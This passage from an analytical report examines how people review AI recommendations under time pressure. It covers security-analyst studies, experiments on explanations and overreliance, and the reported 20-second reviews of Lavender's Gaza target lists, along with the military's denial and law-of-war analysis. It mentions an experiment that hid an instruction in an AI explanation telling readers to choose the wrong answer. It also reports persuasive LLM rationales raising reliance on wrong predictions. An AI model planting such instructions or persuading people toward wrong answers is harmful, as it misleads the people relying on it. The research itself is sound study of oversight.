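The combined version raised accuracy by 17 percentage points over the confidence display and took less than a second longer. If that held up in practice, it would be well worth the extra time for an analyst with 22 seconds per alert. However, Rajhans didn't test a group without explanations, so the results don't show that any of the four is better than no explanation. Rajhans also didn't report accuracy separately for right and wrong AI recommendations. If most recommendations were right, an explanation that just persuaded people to agree would have produced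 high accuracy. Some novices did accept the written reasons uncritically. Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that the sample was small.

Selecting the evidence may help more than explaining it. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) asked 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system, to classify network alerts. Participants saw either all the available data or a smaller set that the software selected as relevant. The software displayed evidence for and against each type of attack but did not recommend an answer. With the smaller set, accuracy rose from 65.4 to 86.5 percent, and the average time fell from 187 to 142 seconds.

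The largest gain came on alerts that the classifier had wrongly labelled as attacks. No participant judged these correctly with all the data, while 7 of the 13 did with the selection. When participants could switch between the two views, accuracy fell back to 65.4 percent and time rose to 183 seconds. They always did this part last, so fatigue may have contributed. Each person judged only four alerts per condition, and experienced analysts might have made better use of the full data.

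Most evidence from working centres covers what analysts do, not whether they are right. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire put to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31 percent concerned computer commands, often what a command did, and 22 percent asked for help with writing. The analysts generally reached the verdict themselves. GPT-4's answers averaged 161 words, which take about 41 seconds to read, nearly twice the 22 seconds available per alert in the earlier example. Analysts have time to read such an answer for a puzzling case they have chosen to investigate, but not for every item in the queue.

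Reading explanations can itself become a burden, which Singh and Mulgund (2025) call "explanation load" in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification with AI Under Infobesity*. The 12 security professionals they interviewed had fewer raw events to go through, but had to read and verify confidence scores, highlighted data and records of where the data came from.

Faster work is therefore a poor measure of success. Casoria and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which analysts with AI help worked 22 to 26 percent faster. Their own model gives the time per task, compared with working unaided, as

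E × η + (1 − E) × (1 + β)

E is the share of AI answers that are correct, η is the time needed to use and check an answer, and β is the extra time lost when the answer is wrong and the analyst has to start again, with η and β both given as fractions of the task's usual time. If E is 0.9, η is 0.75 and β is 0.2, the task takes 0.795 of the usual time, a saving of about 20 percent.

The formula assumes that analysts catch every wrong answer. If they caught none, they would redo nothing, and the time would fall to 0.75. A manager who looked only at throughput would rate the least careful analysts as the most productive.

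## Experiments on explanations read under time pressure

An analyst who accepts an AI's answer without checking it saves time and usually loses nothing, because most answers are right. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice of this kind. People compare the effort of checking advice with what they would gain by catching a mistake. A simple formula, added here for illustration, captures the idea. Checking is worthwhile when

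e × d × C > k

As before, e is the share of recommendations that are wrong, C is the harm from acting on a wrong one, d is the chance that a check catches the error, and k is the time and effort a check takes. If 20 percent of recommendations are wrong, a check catches 90 percent of the errors, and acting on an error loses 10 points, then a check is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 points. People should check if the time and effort are equivalent to losing 1 point, but not if they are equivalent to losing 3.

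Explanations may have failed to reduce overreliance in most earlier experiments because checking them often took about as much effort as doing the task. In one study, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI explained its answer with a list of ingredients. To check the explanation, they had to estimate the calories in each ingredient.

### Mazes and written directions

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route, either highlighted on the maze or written out as a list ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall.

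Highlighting made no clear difference in small and medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, because following a coloured line took much less effort than solving the maze. Written directions contained the same information, but people who had them accepted wrong answers about as often as people with no explanation. A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent also reduced overreliance, as the theory predicts.

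In one version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But software that could detect the crossing could also have corrected the route. A real system usually can't identify which of its recommendations are wrong, so it can't mark them this clearly.

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more broadly that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. They list 29 experimental comparisons from earlier papers. In five of them the explanation allowed verification, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This also happened in three of the other 24, but in those three a recommendation with a confidence score worked too. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification,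 so the pattern is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

Highlighting the evidence for an AI's answer helps readers verify some answers but not others. A reader can confirm at a glance that Einstein was born in Ulm if the AI highlights the sentence saying so in a trusted encyclopedia. But if the AI calls a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader may not notice that the review ends by calling the film terrible.

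An explanation can also help people verify the wrong claim. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. A highlighted route to one exit proves that the route exists, but not that it is the shortest. They expect that people would need to see the best route to each exit to check the answer. A program that tells an officer which of several aircraft is the most urgent threat has the same problem if it gives reasons only for the aircraft it chose.

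### What a deadline should do

Neither paper tested deadlines, but their theories suggest what to expect. Suppose that a person needs 60 seconds to solve a maze alone and 15 seconds to follow a highlighted route. With two minutes, the person can check the answer without the explanation. With 30 seconds, the person can check it with the explanation but would have to guess without it. With five seconds, the person can't finish checking and has to accept or reject the answer largely on trust. If written directions take 50 seconds to follow, only deadlines between 50 and 60 seconds leave enough time to check the answer with them but not without them.

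Time pressure can also discourage people from checking even when they have time. If they have many cases to get through, each second spent on one leaves a second less for the others. In the earlier example, people had to give up 1 point to make a check worth 1.8 points. If time pressure doubles what they give up to 2 points, they should stop checking, even if they could finish before the deadline.

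### Logic puzzles with a timer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test of time pressure. Participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each puzzle listed the alien's symptoms and a set of rules linking symptoms to medicines, and participants chose one of five medicines. Sometimes two medicines were valid, but one treated more of the symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, the inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

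The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 percent of the time, an inferior one 20 percent and a wrong one 20 percent. It gave a one-line explanation for each recommendation, naming an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine. One group of participants saw this advice with the puzzle. A second had to answer first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third received a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without advice, and a fourth had no AI.

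People under time pressure saw one clock for the whole session and another for the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. The second clock turned orange, then red, but they could continue after it ran out. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with clocks and some without.

| Help from the AI | Time per puzzle, no clocks → clocks | Followed inferior or wrong advice | Average score |
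|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 seconds | | 0.66 → 0.51 |
| Advice shown first | 76 → 41 seconds | 41% → 59% | 0.77 → 0.74 |
| Advice after own answer | 79 → 55 seconds | 36% → 44% | 0.79 → 0.76 |
| Random mix | 76 → 54 seconds | 50% → 44% | 0.73 → 0.73 |

Without a timer, the three groups with AI help did not differ significantly in speed, score or overreliance. With a timer, people who saw the advice first were faster than the other two groups but followed flawed advice more often. Their scores were about as good as the other groups', so Swaroop and colleagues concluded that showing advice first gave a better balance of accuracy and time.

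That conclusion depends on how serious a mistake is. The AI's advice was flawed in about 40 percent of puzzles, so an increase in overreliance from 41 to 59 percent means that people followed flawed advice in about 7 more puzzles out of every 100. Half of those would still earn 0.5, and some people would have got the puzzle wrong anyway, so the average score hardly changed. If every flawed recommendation were to attack a friendly aircraft, saving 14 seconds per case would not justify following about seven more of them in every 100 cases.

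Participants who saw the advice first took 41 seconds on average, well within the recommended 60, so the clocks did not simply cut people off before they could finish checking. They were probably hurrying because they had been told to treat as many patients as possible in the session. This makes the experiment more like working through a long queue of targets than responding to a single approaching missile.

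The AI's explanation was easy to check but did not prevent the increase in overreliance. One likely reason is that, as in the maze with three exits, participants could use it to confirm that a medicine was valid but not that it was the best. The experiment cannot show how much the explanation mattered, because no group saw recommendations without one.

An earlier experiment with 159 people gave a weaker result. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without clocks. With the clocks, overreliance on advice shown first rose from 51 to 56 percent, an increase that was not statistically significant. After working with the clocks, people kept much the same pace without them. If this happens outside the laboratory, a team that has spent a week approving recommendations quickly may continue to do so when it has time to examine them.

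People who followed flawed advice more often in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second half too, but personality questionnaires barely predicted who they would be. In an exploratory analysis of hard puzzles under time pressure, making the more reliant people answer before seeing the advice raised their accuracy from 55 to 70 percent. The less reliant people gained little from this and took longer.

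### Whichever answer came first

Two other experiments suggest that people short of time tend to keep the first answer, whether it is theirs or the machine's. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, with an AI prediction on the screen from the start. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. In eight of the 36 cases, the researchers reversed a correct AI prediction. People rejected these false predictions 48 percent of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25.

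Fifteen more seconds cut overreliance from 52 to 33 percent. In the cases the researchers had not altered, people disagreed with the AI about 10 percent of the time, regardless of the time limit. The extra time helped them catch errors without making them more suspicious of the AI in general. They had no explanation to read, so they could use all their time to examine the student's data. The estimate is rough because each person saw only two false predictions at each time limit.

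In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. When people had less time to make their final decision, they were less likely to follow the suggestion and tended to keep their own answer. The effect of shortening the time before the first answer depended on the task.

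Asking an operator to decide before seeing the machine's advice may therefore prevent overreliance but make it harder for good advice to correct a mistake. Swaroop and colleagues' results fit this pattern only partly. When people answered first, time pressure slightly increased their overreliance instead of reducing it. But they also had to give their first answers under time pressure, which may have made them less confident in those answers.

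### How long people look at an explanation

The experiment by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* had no deadline, so it shows how much time people choose to spend. They analysed data from 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Each person made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and made a final choice. The explanations showed which facts about the student had influenced the AI, and in which direction. Some people saw these facts highlighted in the data table, some saw a bar chart, and some read a text.

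People took 1.9 times as long to make the final choice with highlighting as with a suggestion alone, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart and 4.0 times as long with a text explanation. The statistical model's baseline was about 4 seconds, so these ratios correspond to roughly 8, 13 and 16 seconds. Of the three explanations, only highlighting would fit within a 10-second limit.

People took about half as long when the AI agreed with their first choice. The researchers also hid an instruction in one explanation, telling readers to choose the wrong answer. Of the people shown that explanation, 87 percent missed the instruction. The AI had agreed with all of them on that case, which was the easiest in the set, so they had little reason to read on.

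This habit saves time when the shared answer is right, but it makes people least likely to notice an error they share with the machine. The crew of the Vincennes already believed the aircraft was hostile. They might have only glanced at a list of reasons that began with "threat", even if the evidence against that label appeared further down.

The longer explanations also changed more minds, but not always for the better. Among people with no experience of AI, those who read a text explanation switched to the AI's answer 77 percent of the time when it was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. The text persuaded them without helping them tell good advice from bad. Experienced users who read a text explanation switched 51 percent of the time when the AI was right and 37 percent when it was wrong, so they were more selective but rejected about half of the useful corrections. Across all conditions,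 accuracy rose from 65.5 to 72.3 percent, about the same as the AI's 73 percent.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

Specialists may use advice differently from people recruited online. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of cancerous cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI that showed its own estimate, marked the cells it had detected and displayed reference examples. In each round, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

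Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 and 12.2. The AI improved accuracy and may also have reduced the harm from hurrying, but the study did not establish the second effect statistically.

The AI also introduced new mistakes. Laboratories need to know whether at least 25 percent of the cells are cancerous, because some genetic tests are unreliable below that level. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with the AI (7 percent), an expert switched from the correct side of this threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. In 29 others, the AI led an expert to correct a mistake. Average accuracy improved despite the net increase in errors at the threshold. A military test that reports only average accuracy could likewise miss an increase in the errors that matter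 most.

These harmful changes were equally frequent with and without the countdown, at 19 each, but the estimates in those cases were off by 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without. With only 19 cases on each side, this difference could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that experts relied more on the AI under the countdown. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (copying it), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant change. Each additional experience band of about five years lowered reliance by a similar amount. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports almost identical figures, 0.49 and 0.55, but apparently from the same 560 estimates, so it is not independent confirmation.

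The 7 percent cannot be compared with Swaroop and colleagues' 59 percent, because Rosbach and colleagues divided the harmful changes by all estimates, including those where the AI was right, whereas Swaroop and colleagues counted only cases with flawed advice. Rosbach and colleagues also showed every expert the marked cells and reference examples along with the AI's estimate, so their pathology study cannot show whether these explanations helped.

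### Clinicians and a display that fills in as they listen

Emergency clinicians work in conditions closer to those of a ship's combat centre, where information arrives in pieces and people start to decide before they have all of it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 35 emergency clinicians 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. The clinicians heard a spoken report that lasted 91 seconds on average, and had 30 seconds after it ended to finish deciding on questions that included whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

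In some cases, participants had no AI support. In others, a display collected the important findings as the report mentioned them and marked abnormal values. In a third set of cases, the display also added risk levels and recommendations when the report ended. The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the recommendations wrong.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the full display as with no support. They were 1.26 times as high with the findings alone, but that increase was not statistically significant. The difference between the two displays was not significant either, so the study does not prove that adding the recommendations helped.

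The timing of the answers gives another reason for doubt. In about a third of decisions with the full display, the clinician moved on before the recommendation appeared. After a correct recommendation appeared, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one only 15 times. Of the answers they chose during the report and kept, 64 percent were right with the full display, 55 percent with the findings alone, and 56 percent with no support. The recommendations could not have suggested those answers, though they may have raised the percentage by leading some clinicians to change wrong ones.

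Neither display made clinicians slower. This is encouraging for display transparency, because people can absorb such information while they wait for more. However, the spoken report set the pace for everyone, and most final answers came before it ended. A display that took a few extra seconds to read might not have delayed the answer here, but it could delay an operator who has all the data at once and only has to decide.

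Clinicians disagreed about the recommendations. One senior emergency physician valued even a wrong one because "it forces me to stop and think". Twelve participants ignored the recommendations. A surgical trainee worried about contradicting an AI that might have learned from the best doctors, and others feared legal consequences if they rejected its advice. A junior officer might feel similar pressure, especially if the system recorded each rejection.

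### Persuasive explanations from a language model

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) tested fluent written rationales in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. The 320 participants, members of the public recruited online, predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. The language model GPT-4o supplied a prediction, either alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. Each participant made 20 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

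The explanations did not measurably change accuracy. People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave none, and the persuasive style produced a similar but less certain increase. The extremely persuasive style produced no such increase, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. Explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. That comparison was exploratory, but the result agrees with what Spillner and colleagues saw in people without AI experience.

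People took longest to respond to the extremely persuasive explanations. The recorded times leave out part of the delay, because the explanations appeared word by word and the timer started only when the text was complete. When people saw only a prediction, the timer started at once. At the average speed the researchers set, 100 words took about 6 seconds to appear. An average reader needs about 25 seconds to read that many, so most of the reading could still fall within the recorded time.

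The researchers set no deadline, so they did not test whether people in a hurry would skim the text, skip it or trust it more. Any of these is plausible. If people skip the text, its only drawback is the screen space it takes up, but if they trust it because it looks thorough, they may do worse than with the prediction alone.

### Form of explanation and length of deadline

| Study | Explanation | Time limit | Result |
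|---|---|---|---|
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Highlighted route | None | Less overreliance in large mazes |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Written route | None | No better than no explanation |
| Spillner and colleagues | Highlighting, bar chart or text | None | Chart and text changed more minds, often wrongly |
| Marusich and colleagues | Written argument | None | More reliance, same accuracy |
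| *Deciding Fast and Slow* | None | 10 to 25 seconds | Less overreliance with more time |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Marked cells and examples | 10 seconds or none | More reliance under the countdown |
| Swaroop and colleagues | One-line reason | 60 seconds recommended, or none | More overreliance when advice came first |
| Mastrianni and colleagues | Collected findings, with or without recommendations | 30 seconds after the report | Better decisions with both |

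None of these experiments varied both the explanation and the deadline. The studies that compared explanations mostly gave people as long as they liked, and those that compared deadlines showed everyone the same explanation or none. Mastrianni and colleagues compared displays under time pressure, but with only one time limit. So no one has yet tested the prediction that an explanation that can be checked quickly becomes more valuable as time gets shorter, until there is too little time even to check it.

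The results favour visual explanations over written ones when time is short. A highlighted route through the maze reduced overreliance where a written explanation did not, and people took half as long to consider highlighted data as text. But highlighting helped in the maze because it showed the solution. In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, it showed only what had influenced the AI and did not clearly change people's decisions. An operator could likewise look at a coloured track on a map in a second and still have no way to tell whether the machine had identified the aircraft correctly.

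### How far puzzles and clinics resemble combat

The time limits in these experiments are realistic for some military decisions. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide about the Tornado, and an overloaded security analyst may have 22 seconds for an alert. The tasks are less realistic, because the alien puzzles put everything a person needed on the screen, and anyone with enough time could find the right answer. The Patriot crew could not have found the right answer on their display however long they looked, because air traffic control and other units had the evidence.

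Medical decisions are a closer match, since clinicians also have to judge from incomplete and sometimes misleading evidence. But the misleading signs of an injury are not deliberate, whereas an enemy who knows which cues a system highlights can imitate them. An explanation that points the operator to those cues would then make the deception more convincing.

The experiments also contained far more machine errors than a useful military system should make. In most of them, the AI was wrong or gave inferior advice in 20 to 40 percent of cases, so participants had regular reminders to be careful. People make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems, so these experiments may underestimate overreliance on such systems. Higher stakes could reduce overreliance, as the 50-cent bonus did in the mazes.

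The formula for checking shows why these two differences may not cancel out. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases instead of once in five, a check is worth as much as before only if each error is 200 times as harmful. The death of an aircrew easily meets that condition. But the operator feels the effort of every check and may serve for years without seeing one catch an error. In combat, delay can also lead to deaths, whereas participants who took too long over a puzzle only missed the chance to solve another.

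## 2023 and 2024: the reported twenty-second reviews in Gaza

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, published in April 2024 with the Israeli news site Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate bombing targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. One said that he had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, which is as short as some of the time limits in the experiments above. The Israeli military rejects the account.

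### What the officers described

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the characteristics of known militants, then searched for those characteristics in surveillance data on most of the territory's 2.3 million residents. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target.

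All six officers are anonymous, and they did not all make the same claims:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people | Four officers; a senior officer, "B.", called this the peak |
| A review took about 20 seconds | B., describing his own work |
| Reviewers checked only that the person was male | Several officers, including B. |
| About 10 percent of the marked people were wrong | Several officers, citing an internal check |
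| Nobody had to examine Lavender's reasons or the raw intelligence | Several officers, including B. |

B. said he reviewed dozens of people a day and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The check often consisted of listening to a voice. If it was a man's, B. could approve the target, subject to a separate examination of how many civilians the strike might kill.

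In earlier wars, officers used several pieces of evidence to confirm that a person was a senior militant before attacking them, a process they called incrimination. After 7 October, the army extended these attacks to every member of Hamas's military wing. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names by hand and found 90 percent of them correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without further investigation.

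The officers' accounts are not fully consistent. One said that mass strikes on junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war, but the army supposedly did not approve the lists until the end of that period. Another said that the list of people to track grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later. Officers in different units may have seen different practices, so one officer's figure of 20 seconds may not be the army's average.

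### The military's denial

In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), published by The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called some of the claims "baseless in fact". It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and that IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

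In a longer account, the IDF (2024) describes three human decisions. An analyst identifies the target, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It also says that being listed in the database cannot be the only basis for calling someone a militant. The IDF last updated this account in October 2026 and still calls the media reports false.

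Elliott (2024) suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that both sides may be describing something real, because the military describes how the process is supposed to work, while the officers describe how people used it under pressure. He also notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure.

But the IDF also said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, a denial that is harder to reconcile with the officers' account. In a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, an officer from Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He did not name Lavender and could have meant another program, but the military evidently had software that made such predictions.

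### The later challenge

Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote that the reports of decisions within seconds were "likely incorrect", and that Lavender's use instead reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. They cite Dwoskin's 2024 Washington Post investigation, *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, which the NZ Herald also published.

Dwoskin reports longer reviews. In the early days of the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the military's target centre around the clock, and many of the analysts had to vet recommendations from Lavender and from the Gospel, a program that suggests buildings and other sites to attack. Vetting could take from three minutes, nine times as long as B.'s reviews, to five hours.

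Other parts of the investigation, however, support the officers. Two people told Dwoskin that the army had required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that at times the only confirmation required was that the target was male. This person accepted halving the work in wartime but added that "they sometimes cut all the work".

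The Post's reporting therefore shows that not all reviews took only a few seconds, but it doesn't rule out that some did. It doesn't say how many seconds a review took, and it describes the same minimal check that B. said took him 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues' alternative explanation is also compatible with quick reviews. If commanders accepted that one name in ten would be wrong, that would explain why they let officers review names so quickly.

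The two investigations may not be independent, because one of Dwoskin's sources may also have spoken to +972 Magazine. Most of Dwoskin's sources are also anonymous, partly because describing military technology without approval is a crime in Israel. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the military's systems, though it suggests that the military favoured speed over accuracy.

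### How long a proper review would have taken

The total work is the number of names multiplied by the time for each:

37,000 names × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds ≈ 206 hours

At 20 minutes each, the same list would take about 12,300 hours. That sounds prohibitive for a small office, but the target centre was large. If 100 of its 300 soldiers were on duty at any moment, they could together work 2,400 hours a day:

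| Time per name | Total work | Time for 100 people working around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | 2 hours |
| 3 minutes | 1,850 hours | 18 hours |
| 20 minutes | 12,333 hours | 5 days |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 15 days |
| 5 hours | 185,000 hours | 77 days |

The real figures would be higher, because not all the soldiers were analysts and they also had to vet the Gospel's suggestions. But even if only a quarter of them had worked on Lavender's list, they could have spent 20 minutes on each name and finished in about three weeks. They could not have spent five hours, the longest review that Dwoskin reports, on every name at that pace.

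B.'s own figures also suggest that he could have taken longer. If "dozens" means 60 people a day, his 20-second reviews took 20 minutes in total. In an eight-hour shift with no other work, he could have spent eight minutes on each person. He presumably had other duties, but he did not have to keep each review to 20 seconds because of the number of names alone.

### How many names were wrong

An error rate of 10 percent would mean 3,700 wrong names out of 37,000. *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting* (Andersin, 2025) makes the same calculation and says 3,700 people would have been unlawfully targeted if the military had attacked everyone on the list. The military probably did not, since Israeli forces had struck just over 22,000 targets of all kinds by mid-December, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The 3,700 is therefore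 an estimate of wrong names, not of wrongful strikes or deaths. Deaths could be higher or lower, since many of the marked people were never attacked, while a strike on a home could kill a whole family. Two officers said that the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The rate itself is also uncertain. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, the usual margin of error would be

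1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 300) ≈ 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points either way. That would put the number of wrong names between about 2,400 and 5,000, even if nothing changed after the check.

B. said that officers lowered the threshold on days when they ran out of targets, and that Lavender then marked more police and civil defence workers. People just above a lower threshold are less likely to be militants than people with high scores, so the error rate should rise as the list grows. Realities of Algorithmic Warfare, a research programme in Utrecht, notes that the military reportedly tested the accuracy only once and that nobody outside the military can verify the result.

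It is also unclear what counted as correct. +972 Magazine reports that the check measured "affiliation with Hamas", but Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed civilians. One source who had worked with Lavender's developers said they included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, in its training data. If the people who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications.

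### Who set the deadline

The Patriot crew in 2003 believed that a missile would hit them in about a minute, whereas spending another ten minutes on one of Lavender's names would not normally have endangered the officer reviewing it. The people on the list were often at home at night with their families.

The army's demand for targets mostly set the pace. B. recalled superiors shouting, "Bring us more targets." Another officer added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. A New York Times investigation, summarised by Common Dreams, found that the air force quickly used up a database of carefully vetted targets and pressed for thousands more. According to Country News, the Times interviewed over 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped select or vet targets.

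Software made it possible to meet that demand. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts had once produced 50 new targets in Gaza a year, while the Gospel produced 100 a day, about 730 times the earlier rate. Without many more reviewers, each target would get far less attention. The commander of Unit 8200 had written in a 2021 book that people were a "bottleneck" in finding targets and in approving them.

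Waiting was still risky, because a militant left alive could fire a rocket or fight the Israeli troops who later entered Gaza. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America told Dwoskin that finding and removing enemy capabilities faster would shorten the war and reduce casualties. One of the officers who defended the use of Lavender said that in war there is no time to incriminate every target. The risk of waiting is a reason to review the most dangerous people first, but it applies least to the junior militants who made up most of the list, whom the same officer considered too unimportant to justify the work.

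One step did have a physical deadline. A program called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked person entered a family home, and that person might soon leave again. Analysts could have checked who the person was days earlier, while they waited for the alert. At the last moment, they would only have needed to check whether the person was still in the house and who else was there. Yet +972 Magazine reports that bombs sometimes hit houses the target had already left, because officers had not checked in real time.

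### Which mistakes a sex check can catch

The officers assumed that a marked woman was probably a mistake, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. The check therefore did remove some errors at very little cost. It could not catch any error in which the wrong person was a man:

| Mistake | Does a sex check catch it? | What else a reviewer would need |
|---|---|---|
| A militant's wife now has his phone | Yes | |
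| His son, his brother or another man now has it | No | Recent calls, compared with an older recording of his voice |
| A man shares a militant's name and nickname | No | Identity number, address or family records |
| A policeman or relative communicates like a militant | Only if a woman | The content of the messages, or a human source |
| A man has left Hamas | No | Evidence of what he does now |

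According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that militants had given to a son, an older brother or some other man, so checking that the target was male missed most of them. As an illustration, if a fifth of the 3,700 wrong names belonged to women, the check would have removed 740 names and left 2,960.

B. argued against relying more on human reviewers because everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical program more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. Grief and anger could distort a decision about whom to add to a list, but they cannot make the list less accurate if reviewers can only remove names. At worst, an angry reviewer approves every name, which leaves the program's errors as they were.

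### A reason that nobody has to read

Lavender's score was the shortest kind of machine rationale. A fuller one might have listed the features behind the score: "Score 82. In a messaging group with a known militant. Changed phone twice this year. Changed address twice." An average reader can read these 18 words in about five seconds, well within a 20-second review.

The features would also have made many innocent people look suspicious, since each could be true of a civilian. In a war, people flee their homes and lose their phones, and relatives of militants share messaging groups with them. A reviewer could have used the features to understand the score, but not to verify it.

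A more useful line would state the weakest point in the evidence: "Phone last matched to this man's voice 14 months ago; current user unconfirmed." It takes about three seconds to read and identifies the mistake that B. considered most common. The reviewer would then need a few minutes to find a recent call and compare the voices. It isn't known whether Lavender held the data to produce such a warning, but a reviewer who was listening to a voice would already have had part of the evidence.

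The rules that the officers described did not require them to read the rationale, so no version of it would have helped much. Dwoskin reports that analysts in Unit 8200 could double-click to see the information behind a prediction. Senior commanders, however, were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so they had no reason to ask how a machine had produced it. A former senior official doubted that even the people who prepared the reports always knew the source.

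The experiments on overreliance suggest that people check advice when a mistake would be worse for them than the effort of checking. A rationale can make checking easier, but the army's policy also determined how much a mistake mattered to the reviewer. One officer said that the army treated mistakes "statistically", and another said that it was not worth spending time on a junior militant.

The price of checking can be estimated. If 10 percent of the names are wrong and a 20-minute review catches 80 percent of the errors, an assumed figure, then the work needed to find one wrong name is

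20 minutes / (0.10 × 0.80) = 250 minutes

or a little over four hours. A policy of not checking implies that four hours of an analyst's time were worth more than sparing a person wrongly marked for death, along with anyone else in the house. A better rationale might reduce the four hours to one, but would make no difference if the army was unwilling to spend even that.

Reasons that reviewers don't read could still be of some use later. Andersin notes that investigators of possible war crimes need to trace how a system arrived at a recommendation. If the software stored its reasons at the time, investigators could find out which data had led it to recommend the wrong man. Reviewers who knew this might also take more care, though that would depend on somebody investigating.

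### The duty to verify targets

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. Israel has not joined the protocol, but Andersin treats the principle of precautions as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

The IDF describes the law as permitting attacks on members of organised armed groups and on people taking a direct part in hostilities, and being male does not establish that someone is either. Andersin argues that if such reviews happened even occasionally, they raise serious legal concerns, because officers would have checked a person's sex instead of whether they were a lawful target. Human Rights Watch (2024) also found that four digital tools the military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations,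 which risked leading it to break the laws of war.

The rule sets no minimum review time, as Andersin acknowledges. What is feasible depends on the time, staff and information available, so a crew facing a missile may lawfully do much less checking than an analyst working through a list of targets. It is harder to decide whether a military can use a shortage of time to justify brief checks when it created that shortage by generating more targets than its staff could examine. Allowing this would weaken the duty whenever a commander bought faster software, but forbidding it might force an army at war with tens of thousands of fighters to delay attacking many of them for weeks while its analysts caught up.

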